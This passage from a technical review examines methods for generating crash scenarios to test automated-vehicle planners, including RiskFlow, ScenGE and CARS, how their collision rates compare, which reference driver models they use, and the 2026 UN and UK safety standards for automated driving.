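Repeated denoising is slow, particularly in a closed-loop test, where the generator has to replan as the scene changes. CrashDiffuser takes about 15 seconds of computing on a high-end chip for every second of driving. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated denoising with a single step.

Their model is a flow model. Where a diffusion model removes noise bit by bit, a flow model learns the direction in which to carry noise towards data. During training it sees mixtures z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a*, where a* is a recorded sequence of accelerations and turning rates. The straight path from ε to a* has the constant velocity a* − ε. A network u learns the average velocity over an interval, so a single evaluation covers the whole distance:

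a = ε + u(ε, 0, 1).

A vehicle model turns these actions into a trajectory. Guidance makes 30 small corrections to the actions after they have been generated. It applies only to a few vehicles, between two and ten in the experiments. The system selects them before the run by time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would meet if they kept their present motion. The corrections bring each selected vehicle closer to the nearest unselected vehicle, while a second term keeps the selected vehicle on the road.

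The one-step model took 48.6 seconds to generate a scene with five guided vehicles. Three diffusion models took 1.7, 3.8 and 18.2 minutes on the same hardware with the same number of corrections, so the one-step model was only about twice as fast as the quickest. Its realism score was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for STRIVE. The score combines time off the road, distance from the recording and how natural the accelerations are.

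The collision results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues count a scene as a success if any two vehicles collide, even if neither is the ego vehicle. With five guided vehicles, the full system produced a collision in 46% of 100 scenes, compared with 44% without the collision-seeking term and 49% with no guidance at all. Most of the collisions evidently come from flaws in the underlying traffic model, and a planner under test may not be involved in them.

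### Which figures can be compared

Because so many studies use STRIVE as a baseline, its results show how much the test conditions matter.

| Generator | Its collision rate | STRIVE's rate in the same test | What counts as a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffScene, by Xu and colleagues | 79–87% | 53–73% | Guided vehicle hits ego vehicle |
| AdvDiffuser, by Xie and colleagues | 11.0% | 10.3% | Ego vehicle crashes |
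| *LD-Scene* | 40.8% | 22.7% | Guided vehicle hits ego vehicle |
| RiskFlow, by Li and colleagues | 46% | about 53% | Any two vehicles collide |

The last STRIVE figure is converted from a score on which 0 stands for roughly 34% of scenes and 1 for roughly 56%. STRIVE's rate alone ranges from 10% to 73%, depending on the planner, the scenes and the definition of a collision. Comparisons are therefore meaningful mainly within a row, and DiffScene's 87% and LD-Scene's 41% don't show which is the better generator.

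Generation speed also varies widely. LD-Scene needed 229 seconds per scenario, less than 40% of STRIVE's time. AdvDiffuser, which is guided by a small network trained to predict collisions, ran in real time, at more than ten updates a second. But it raised the collision rate only to 11.0%, from 8.5% with plain replay. The AdvDiffuser paper ends by questioning how much highly improbable hazards help to make automated driving safer, and suggests estimating how likely each scenario is in real traffic.

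### Learning from crashes

One response to that doubt is to learn from real crashes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this without diffusion in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. They train a variational autoencoder only on moments of collision, each described by seven numbers for the two vehicles' relative position, heading and speeds. In its latent space, crashes separate almost perfectly into frontal impacts, left-side scrapes and right-side scrapes. The method then makes small changes to the weights of an ordinary motion predictor until the predicted movement ends in the chosen type of crash. It limits the total change much as Dyro and colleagues do.

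On one-way roads, when the method aimed for a left-side scrape, it produced a collision in 20.0% of runs and the requested type of collision in 14.7%. A baseline that picked the riskiest predicted movement reached 1.7% and 1.2%. The method did worse than the baseline on frontal impacts, producing the requested type in 0.6% of runs compared with the baseline's 1.6%. At intersections, where the traffic included cyclists and pedestrians, the method beat the baseline on all three collision types.

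Despite the title, the crashes in these experiments are synthetic. Lu and colleagues made the one-way examples by combining German motorway trajectories recorded at different times so that the vehicles overlapped. They made the intersection examples by running a motion predictor until it produced a collision. The experiments show that the method can learn from crash data, but not whether real crashes would form the same neat groups. Peng and colleagues used reconstructed real crashes and found that impact develops through a sequence of intention, awareness of risk and emergency response, which data from the moment of contact alone would miss.

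### One failure or the distribution of failures

All these generators try to produce crashes, but a collection of crashes does not show how a planner usually fails. A planner might fail mostly when cars cross from the left and occasionally when they cross from the right. If crashes from the right are easier to generate, an optimiser may return only those, and an engineer would then fix the rare fault and leave the common one.

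Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, instead tried to sample failures in the proportions in which they occur. Their ego vehicle crosses an intersection with one other car and measures that car's relative position and velocity through a noisy sensor. The diffusion model generates the sensor's errors at 23 successive moments and leaves the other driver's behaviour to the simulator. For a starting state s, the target is

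p(ε | collision, s) ∝ P(collision | ε, s) · p(ε),

where ε is now the sequence of errors. A sequence that causes a crash but would almost never occur gets little weight, however violent the crash.

The model needs no crash data to start training. It proposes error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that bring the cars closest together. As this repeats, the proposed sequences gradually go from causing near misses to causing collisions. An earlier paper from 2024, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used the same idea on five test problems, each with a fixed starting state, whereas the Stanford team's model accepts any starting state at the intersection.

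To check the proportions, the team also ran about 771 million simulations with random errors, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. The table compares the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits a single normal distribution to the failures. Coverage, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the variety among the true failures a method reproduces.

| Other car comes from | Crash rate, random errors | Crash rate, diffusion | Crash rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
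|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (as the ego vehicle does) | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

Crash counts alone can mislead. In the northern case, the cross-entropy method produced almost three times as many crashes as the diffusion model, but they were more alike and missed about half of the variety. In the western case, the diffusion model also missed more than half of the variety.

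For trade-off scenarios, such a sample could show how often a planner hits the pedestrian and how often it hits the second car across the range of situations, whereas a single worst case shows only one choice. These proportions would still depend on the assumed probabilities. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so their crash rates apply to the simulator, not to any real intersection.

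### Whose danger the objectives measure

Like any objective that measures only danger, DiffScene's does not distinguish trade-offs from avoidable collisions. In the street scene, if the planner brakes and hits the pedestrian, the score would be the same whether the next lane is empty or contains an occupied car, other things being equal, because the objective ignores the other manoeuvres the planner could have chosen.

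LD-Scene has the same gap, and its penalty for hitting bystanders treats harm to a third party as a defect in the scenario. RiskFlow rewards danger between other vehicles, but only as a side effect of its definition, which doesn't account for what the ego vehicle could have done about that danger. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses one diffusion model both to drive and to attack, and guides a single vehicle that the tester picks by hand. Its pedestrians only repeat their recorded movements, so the guidance cannot make a pedestrian step into the road.

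Including the severity of injury does not fill the gap by itself. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generates traffic at a requested level of risk and then renders it as video. Its formula gives each road user i a risk R_i, which grows with closing speed, falls with distance and includes a severity factor for the type of road user. But the generator works with one number per moment, either the sum of the R_i or the largest of them. A scene with a risk of 6 from the pedestrian and 2 from the car has the same sum and the same maximum as a scene with 2 from the pedestrian and 6 from the car, so the number does not capture how risk is divided between them, which is what defines a trade-off.

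Guidance does not require such an objective. DiffScene's second network learns from scored examples, so a tester could run several manoeuvres in each simulated scene, score how the harm is distributed among the people involved, and train the network to predict that score. This would multiply the number of simulations by the number of manoeuvres. Guidance would also steer generation towards scenes where the network overestimates the score, so the tester would have to simulate each generated scene again, with every manoeuvre, before accepting it as a trade-off.

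## ScenGE: using surrounding traffic to close off the ego vehicle's escape routes

A single dangerous road user rarely creates a trade-off, because the ego vehicle can usually brake or steer away. In the street scene, only the occupied car in the next lane prevents a harmless swerve. STRIVE and DiffScene focus on the vehicle that hits the ego vehicle, so other traffic blocks the ego vehicle's escape only by chance. ScenGE, a generator developed mainly at Beihang University in Beijing, moves other vehicles to block the escape routes.

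In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single attacking vehicle leaves the ego vehicle a way to escape. They optimised the attacker's path against a particular planner, held that path fixed, and then searched for an ego trajectory that reacts after one second, stays on the road, avoids all other road users and keeps at least 4 metres from the attacker. The search failed for only 15% of attacks. The share with no escape is probably lower, because the search also rejected escapes that passed closer than 4 metres. Seyam and colleagues add that stopping usually avoids the collision when there is one attacker and no cross traffic.

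### A language model proposes the threat

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. The first stage starts with a sentence describing a harmless scene, such as the ego car driving across a corner. It then retrieves relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic regulations from American, German and Chinese manuals, 100 questions and answers from driving-licence tests, and 14 types of pre-crash situation from a US government report.

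A language model, QwQ-32B, uses these entries to propose one road user who will endanger the ego vehicle. The regulations and licence questions describe what people should do, and ScenGE prompts the model for a plausible violation. The model's output gives the road user's type, position and behaviour, along with the type of road and the state of the traffic lights. ScenGE puts these values into a template written in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes, and runs the result in the CARLA simulator. One script can produce many variations, which reduces the compute per scenario to about 0.024 GPU-hours, or 86 seconds.

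The choice of language model made little difference, with a collision rate of 81.3% for GPT-4o and 82.0% for QwQ-32B. Removing the licence questions lowered the rate to 77.4%, while removing the crash types lowered it only to 80.5%.

### Four cars close in

The second stage adds ten background vehicles, lets CARLA's traffic manager drive them, and records their paths. It then picks the four that seem most relevant to the ego vehicle and the main threat, using attention, a standard way for neural networks to score how strongly one item relates to another:

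M_a = (τ_ego, τ_adv) · (τ_1, …, τ_N)ᵀ / √d + M_m + log M_d.

The first term multiplies the trajectories of the ego vehicle and the main threat by those of the N background vehicles. Here, d is the dimension of a trajectory. M_m prevents the score at each moment from depending on later moments, and M_d gives recent moments more weight. ScenGE adds up each vehicle's scores over time and keeps the four vehicles with the highest totals. For each of them, it finds the moment with the highest score and makes 60% of the path around that moment adjustable.

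The formula has no learned weights, so it measures how similar two paths are, which is only a rough guide to which car could block an exit.

ScenGE then adjusts each selected path τ_i using

L = λ₁‖τ_i − τ_ego‖ + λ₂‖Δ²τ_i‖² + λ₃D.

The first term is the distance to the ego vehicle, and the second measures abrupt changes in motion. D is the distance between the background vehicle and the straight line from the ego vehicle to the main threat. When D is zero, the background vehicle is directly on the line of sight. If the main threat is a pedestrian 20 metres straight ahead of the ego vehicle, and a van is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, D is 1 metre.

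According to the text, the method minimises D and the distance to the ego vehicle, and penalises abrupt motion. But the printed formula maximises L, and the text describes updates that increase it. Followed literally, the formula would push the background cars away from the ego vehicle and off the line of sight, and make their movements jerky. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, since the published example shows the intended behaviour, but anyone who rebuilds ScenGE from the paper has to correct the formula. The weights also need checking, because the largest, 0.5, is on smoothness in the 2025 preprint but on the line of sight in the version Liu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

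Even with the sign corrected, no term measures whether an escape route is blocked. A car close behind the ego vehicle scores as well as one close beside it, although only the car beside it blocks a swerve. D can also be zero for a car on the far side of the pedestrian, where it doesn't hide the pedestrian from the ego vehicle.

Unlike filling the next lane, hiding the pedestrian delays the planner's reaction. This can turn an avoidable scenario into a trade-off or, if the delay is too long, an unavoidable scenario.

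In the final test, the background cars follow their new paths as a fixed script and, like replayed traffic, do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows down early, the blocking cars may therefore drive past and leave the lane open.

### What the headline figure measures

Liu and colleagues tested ScenGE on SafeBench, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. They used eight base scenarios, including a lane change, an unprotected left turn and a vehicle running a red light. Each scenario has ten routes, and each method generated ten cases per route, for a total of 800 cases per method. They tested driving policies trained with three common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, averaged over policies and scenarios.

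| Generator | Collision rate | ScenGE's lead, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 0.401 | 41.9 |
| AdvSim | 0.417 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 0.440 | 38.0 |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | 0.493 | 32.7 |
| ChatScene | 0.751 | 6.9 |
| ScenGE | 0.820 | – |

The paper's headline claim of a 31.96% improvement is the mean of ScenGE's leads over five baselines, given in percentage points in the right-hand column. Four of those baselines are much weaker than the fifth, ChatScene, and they raise the mean. ScenGE's lead over ChatScene, which also uses a language model, is 6.9 points, and ChatScene did slightly better in two of the eight scenarios.

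ScenGE's lead over ChatScene may not be robust. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ChatScene at 0.831 and ScenGE at 0.820 on the same eight scenarios. Its ScenGE figures match the original ones to two decimals in every scenario, but its figures for the older baselines are much higher than those in the table, so the test conditions probably differed.

The ScenePilot paper reports a collision rate of 0.893 for its own generator, which optimises only one vehicle and looks for situations that are physically solvable but that the policy fails to solve. A generator can therefore reach a high collision rate without blocking the ego vehicle's escape routes, so ScenGE's rate of 0.820 does not by itself show that its cars blocked them.

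The policies' limited input is part of the explanation. In SafeBench they receive four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the rate of turn, and whether a vehicle is in front. This input doesn't show whether the next lane is free, so a policy has no basis for choosing between swerving and braking. When Ruan and colleagues replayed one set of left-turn scenarios on several kinds of planner, the three reinforcement-learning policies crashed in 57% to 88% of cases, while two end-to-end planners with much richer input crashed in 15% and 16%.

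### How much the extra cars add

The most direct test would be to run the same scenarios with and without the blocking cars, but for the three policies, Liu and colleagues varied only the number of adjusted cars. The collision rate was 80.3% with two cars, 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six. They suggest that six cars get in one another's way and make the policy drive more cautiously. If each figure comes from 2,400 runs (800 cases on three policies), the difference between two and four cars is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it.

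They did make the direct comparison for LMDrive, a planner built on a large model that handles images and language. Its driving score, out of 100, was 87.7 on harmless routes, 83.7 with the main threat alone and 80.4 with the adjusted traffic added. The last drop, 3.3 points, is smaller than the reported spread of about five points. It also came mostly from LMDrive completing less of its route, since the part of the score that penalises crashes and other infractions barely changed (0.90 to 0.89).

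Adding traffic does little on its own, because a car has to be in a particular place at a particular moment to close an exit. When Ruan and colleagues put 30 or 50 ordinary cars around ScenePilot's attacker in the left-turn scenario, the collision rate rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) builds that requirement into the selection. Its generator assigns one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to reduce the ego vehicle's room to escape, and it scores these helpers on position and timing. If the ego vehicle escapes, the generator tries again, up to five times. If the ego vehicle escaped by braking, the generator introduces the danger later to leave less distance to stop. If it escaped by steering, the generator blocks the sides more tightly.

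In recorded traffic, KG-ASG caused a collision in 92.6% of scenes when the ego vehicle only replayed its path. Against three controllers that could react, it caused a collision in 39% to 47% of scenes on the first attempt and 52% to 55% after retries. The controllers still avoided a collision in nearly half the scenes, even though helpers were placed to block their escape routes.

KG-ASG forbids the helper vehicles to touch the ego vehicle, so that every collision has one clear cause. Without assigned roles and this rule, 43.6% of the generated scenarios involved collisions with several vehicles. But if a planner swerves to avoid hitting the main threat and hits the car alongside, KG-ASG treats the run as invalid. A trade-off test would have to keep that run, because it shows whom the planner put at risk.

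### Retraining, road tests and a survey

Liu and colleagues retrained the SAC policy on generated scenes from eight routes per scenario and tested it on the other two. The policy collided in 3.1% of runs after training on ScenGE's scenes, compared with 4.3% for ChatScene's and 13.5% to 21.6% for the other generators'. Liu and colleagues describe the 3.1% as a reduction, but their table lists 0.031 as the collision rate after retraining. The actual reduction was probably far larger, since Ruan and colleagues measured a collision rate of 85.4% before retraining in a similar test.

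As with DiffScene, such a large improvement suggests that most of the collisions were avoidable, perhaps by slowing down before the other cars closed in. On 140 segments of real recordings, the retrained policy also stayed 21.7% closer to the human driver's path, though this is weak evidence of safety.

The team then ran two of the scenarios with a real automated vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each at limited speed. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 runs, and failed to change course for a scooter that accelerated towards it during a left turn in 9 of 15. These failures are serious, but the small number of runs makes their rates uncertain. The 95% interval for the pedestrian test is about 45% to 92%. There were also no matching runs without the surrounding vehicles, so the effect of blocking cannot be separated from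 the difficulty of the original hazard.

Thirty licensed drivers watched 40 videos of generated scenarios in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The scores were close to the maximum, and the survey included no videos of real emergencies or of other generators' scenarios for comparison, so it shows only that drivers did not find the scenarios absurd.

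### Planners that barely react

Blocking an escape route matters only if the planner would have used it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether six recent planners react to a sudden hazard at all. Four build on models that handle images and language, and two on models that generate video. The benchmark takes real driving scenes and inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the ego vehicle would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Everything else in the images stays the same, so any change in the planned trajectory is a response to the inserted object.

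Most of the planners hardly responded. With two seconds' warning, seeing a pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points for four of the six, and seeing a car raised it by at most 5.6. AutoVLA's plan moved by less than 5 centimetres on average in 34.9% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did best with a standing pedestrian, improving by 35.7 points, but it still produced an unsafe plan in 62% of cases.

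Poor visibility does not explain this, because a standard object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images. Two of the planners write out their reasoning before they plan. For most inserted pedestrians, they wrote that the vehicle should slow down or stop, but usually planned too little braking. Seyam and colleagues found a similar pattern in closed-loop tests of another planner, DiffusionDrive, which had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions.

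The weakness seems easy to reduce. Brief further training on edited scenes increased the benefit of seeing the hazard from 0.5 to 41.4 points for one planner, ReCogDrive, with almost no drop in its ordinary driving score. The improvement carried over to animals, which the training scenes did not include. ReactBench-AD is an open-loop test with one kind of hazard, so it does not cover a planner that reacts late but keeps correcting.

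Given these results, a trade-off test needs a control run of each scenario without the blocking car. If a planner hits the pedestrian even when the next lane is empty, hitting the pedestrian when the lane is occupied doesn't show how it weighs one person against another. The tester should treat the outcome as a choice only if the planner moves into the next lane when it is empty.

### What a collision rate leaves out

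Liu and colleagues illustrate an example very close to the street scene. A pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction while one background car occupies the adjacent lane and another blocks the view. They conclude that the ego vehicle cannot take safe evasive action, which makes the scenario a good candidate for a trade-off.

The results cannot confirm it, because the main measure is the collision rate. The same is true of newer generators such as *Any2Critical* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average rate of 89.69%. Like nuPlan's collision score, this rate does not record which road user the policy hit or how hard. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that such a rate does not even distinguish a planner that ignores a hazard from one that reacts too late. It also does not show what else the policy could have done, and if hard braking would have saved everyone, the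 collision was an ordinary planning failure.

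## CARS: separating planner failures from collisions nobody could avoid

A generated crash is evidence against a planner only if better driving would have prevented it. If another car swerves into the lane a metre from the bumper, every planner crashes, and the test cannot be used to distinguish good planners from bad ones. A tester looking for trade-offs instead needs scenarios in which no harmless manoeuvre exists, so a single successful escape rules a scenario out.

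*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CARS, short for Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation. CARS generates crashes, then replays each one with a simulated careful driver in place of the planner. If the careful driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the crash to the planner.

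### Choosing an attacker and training it

At every simulation step, CARS describes each nearby vehicle by 13 numbers, including its distance from the ego vehicle, closing speed and time to collision. A classifier converts these into a probability that the vehicle is the main threat, and the vehicle with the highest probability becomes the adversary. Another vehicle replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, so a brief swerve doesn't cause a switch. The adversary changed in 12–16% of runs.

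A diffusion model then generates the adversary's acceleration and turning rate for the next two seconds. For each moment, it predicts a weighted mixture of eight normal distributions instead of the usual one, so the same traffic can lead to clearly different actions. After training on recorded traffic, the model is trained further with reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulation. The reward increases as the adversary gets closer to the ego vehicle, both lengthwise and sideways. It also includes a bonus for a collision and a penalty for taking too long.

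Xiao and colleagues describe this objective as aware of attribution, but the printed reward has no term for the careful driver. The replay only sorts the crashes afterwards. If CARS favours avoidable crashes, it is probably because its reward encourages a sustained approach, which gives a careful driver time to respond. Replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution reduced the share of crashes attributed to the planner from 88.7% to 45.2% and raised the share of time steps with physically implausible motion from 0.04% to 27.4%.

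### Replaying the crash with a reference driver

The replay keeps the adversary's trajectory τ fixed and sends the ego vehicle along its original path, but a reference driver now controls the speed. If C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, CARS attributes the crash to the planner when

C(planner, τ) = 1 and C(reference, τ) = 0.

The main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), one of two driver models in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 seconds. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the gap would be too short if the other car braked hard, and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. Braking takes about half a second to reach its maximum.

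CARS repeats the check with a Japanese model, CC-JP. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the version in the UN regulation. When a car cuts in, the modelled driver notices only once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at 7.6 m/s² if a collision is less than two seconds away. The third reference model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses formulas for safe distances. All three models assume an attentive driver who brakes but never steers.

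The table shows the share of crashes that each reference driver avoided. SafeSim is a diffusion-based generator, and Bezier-CAT uses fixed rules to steer an attacker onto an interception course.

| Generator and traffic data | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets (nuScenes) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese motorways (AD4CHE) | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabout (RounD) | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
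| SafeSim, nuScenes | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, nuScenes | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, nuScenes | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

CARS produces more crashes that a braking driver could have prevented. The result also held when Xiao and colleagues tested two other planners. The FSM avoided 87.8% and 86.0% of the crashes for those planners. The SafeSim figure is less certain because it comes from only about 29 crashes.

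STRIVE's 7.3% is far below the 86.8% of crashes for which its own solution filter found an escape. The two figures come from different planners and scenes, and they rest on different definitions of an avoidable crash. STRIVE's filter can steer and uses information about the future, whereas the FSM can only brake, and only after a delay.

In CARS, the reference driver (the FSM) avoided 362 nuScenes crashes, and only 26 of them required it to brake at close to its limit. Crashes this easy to avoid are useful for finding faults in a planner, but they are very unlike moral trade-offs. Attributing a crash to the planner also doesn't settle who is legally to blame, since the planner may have failed to avoid a crash that another driver caused by cutting in illegally.

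### How 0.4 seconds changes the verdict

Suppose a car pulls out of a side road and stops across the ego vehicle's lane, 28 metres ahead. The ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and can brake at a constant 7 m/s². With a reaction time of t seconds, the distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2b) = 14t + 14 metres.

A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs 24.5 metres to stop and ends up 3.5 metres short of the car, so the crash counts as avoidable. A driver who takes 1.15 seconds, the Japanese model's total, needs 30.1 metres and hits the car at about 20 km/h, so the same crash counts as unavoidable. The classification changes at a reaction time of exactly one second.

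Stopping distance also depends on the assumed braking. If braking builds up gradually to a maximum of 6 m/s², as in the FSM, even the driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds would need about 30 metres to stop. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise found that the estimated chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model.

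If an occupied car were in the next lane, the slower driver would seem to face a trade-off. An automated car that reacted in 0.3 seconds would need only 18.2 metres and could stop in time. To determine whether the planner really had to choose, a tester should therefore use the ego vehicle's reaction time rather than a human's.

It is also unclear whether the reference drivers behave like careful people. Olleja and colleagues tested the two UN models on 38 real near-crashes from American roads, in which a car cut in and the human driver braked in time. Twenty-four of them would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. The Japanese model crashed in three of those 24 and typically braked half a second later than the human had.

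The FSM avoided every crash, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human did, and in five cases more than two seconds before. It sometimes responded to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore. A careful human might therefore also have had some of the crashes that CARS attributes to a planner, even though earlier braking would have prevented them.

### The legal standard in late 2026

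Regulators use the same idea to decide how safe an automated car must be. In the 2021 text of UN Regulation 157, reproduced by Lexploria, an automated lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". In the street scene, swerving around the pedestrian would cause another collision, so this duty does not determine what the car should do.

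A broader UN rule, draft Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems in general. It requires them to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The UN vehicle forum adopted the text in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month later. However, the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the rule is not yet in force in early December 2026. It will take effect only if no more than one-fifth of them object.

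The regulation also doesn't specify how to measure this standard. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver. They could use a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour directly, or combine the two, with no method presumed better. A manufacturer could therefore give its reference driver a reaction time that makes more of its cars' crashes look unpreventable, unless the approval authority challenges the choice.

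The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a statement of safety principles that aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The official text, updated to June 2026, still lists this part of the Act as not yet in force, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle under it until a statement takes effect. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, consultation on a draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

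The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" and lists ten principles for how a vehicle should behave, without a fixed definition of careful and competent driving. The sixth, which applies directly to trade-offs, is that vehicles should minimise potential harm and also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. These aims can conflict. If the manoeuvre with the least total harm usually endangers pedestrians, a car that always chooses it could shift risk onto them as a group.

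### When the reference driver crashes too

Xiao and colleagues state exactly what a successful replay proves. For each crash, let P be 1 if a given set of responses contains one that avoids the collision, and 0 if it does not. Then

P(FSM) ≤ P(any braking) ≤ P(any manoeuvre).

The FSM brakes in only one way, so other manoeuvres might avoid some of the crashes it doesn't. The 88.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of crashes that some manoeuvre could have avoided, provided the adversary keeps to its recorded trajectory.

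The inequality gives no such guarantee when the FSM fails. The FSM crashed in 46 of the 408 nuScenes cases, but braking earlier, braking harder or swerving might have prevented any of those crashes. All three reference drivers crashed in only 2.2% of cases, about nine, and none of the three can steer. The three near-crashes in which the Japanese model crashed confirm the problem, because real drivers had avoided those collisions by braking. A tester who collected CARS's unattributed crashes and called them trade-offs would probably include many that could have been avoided without harming anyone.

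Other tests cover more manoeuvres, though not always thoroughly. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a generator built on language models, counts a crash as avoidable if there was enough room to stop or five metres of free space to the side at any sampled moment shortly beforehand. Theodoridis and colleagues call a collision unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² would prevent it. With half a second's warning, 22% and 28% of the samples in their two datasets met this definition.

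Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for a specific manoeuvre that avoids the collision. Their optimiser adjusts the ego vehicle's acceleration and turning rate within physical limits. If it fails, it restarts from the most promising of 585 simple manoeuvres that combine speed changes with sideways shifts of up to one lane. Because the optimiser knows what the attacker will do, the team also tested each scenario with plain braking, which needs no such knowledge. Braking at no more than 2.0 m/s² prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenarios, so none was close to forcing a trade-off.

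Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate the result of the best possible driving from a given state s:

V(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t).

Here h is positive whenever the ego vehicle is too close to another vehicle and −1 otherwise. The inner maximum gives the value of h at the worst moment of a drive, and the outer minimum selects the policy that makes this value lowest. If V is above zero, no policy keeps the ego vehicle safe. FREA uses this to avoid generating such situations, but a search for trade-offs could use it to find them.

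In practice, a neural network estimates V from recorded simulator drives, so a positive value is only a prediction. The estimate is least reliable in the rare situations of most interest. It also doesn't distinguish a trade-off from a crash in which every manoeuvre hits the same person.

| Test | Responses considered | Reaction delay |
|---|---|---|
| FSM, as used in CARS | Braking at up to 6 m/s² | 0.75 s |
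| CC-JP, as used in CARS | Braking at 7.6 m/s² | 1.15 s |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Constant braking at up to 8 m/s² | None |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | Stopping at 6.5 m/s², or free space to the side | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Braking and steering, found by optimisation | 0.6 s |
| Chen and colleagues | Any policy, as estimated by a network | None |

Even a wide search can miss a way to avoid a collision. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) tries a finite set of responses to a vehicle emerging from a blind spot, and notes that failing to find a safe response within the search budget does not prove that none exists. In its tests, the ego vehicle could have avoided every hidden vehicle that would have hit it on its planned path.

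A stronger method is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the ego vehicle could reach within its braking and steering limits. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes its use to find inevitable collision states, from which every manoeuvre ends in a crash. At each moment, the calculation removes the positions that other road users will occupy. If no reachable positions remain, the collision was unavoidable. An approximate calculation can still prove this if its errors only make the reachable area too large.

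The tester should therefore make opposite assumptions for the two purposes. To show that a planner should have avoided a crash, the tester should give the reference driver slow reactions and moderate brakes, so that the result is convincing if this driver avoids it. To show that no harmless manoeuvre existed, the tester should assume instant reactions and the best brakes and tyres available, because if that car cannot escape, a real one could not either. This rule excludes some genuine trade-offs in which only the idealised car could escape, but it keeps ordinary planning failures out of the set.

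A trade-off test also needs a stricter definition of "escape" than these tests use. Zeng and colleagues, like nuPlan's scoring, excuse the ego vehicle when another vehicle hits it from behind. They needed this exception for 14 of their 284 scenarios. A trade-off test has to count the injuries from such crashes. It also has to include pedestrians and cyclists, whereas all road users in CARS are vehicles.

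## A planner that divides risk among road users: the Munich algorithm and its successors

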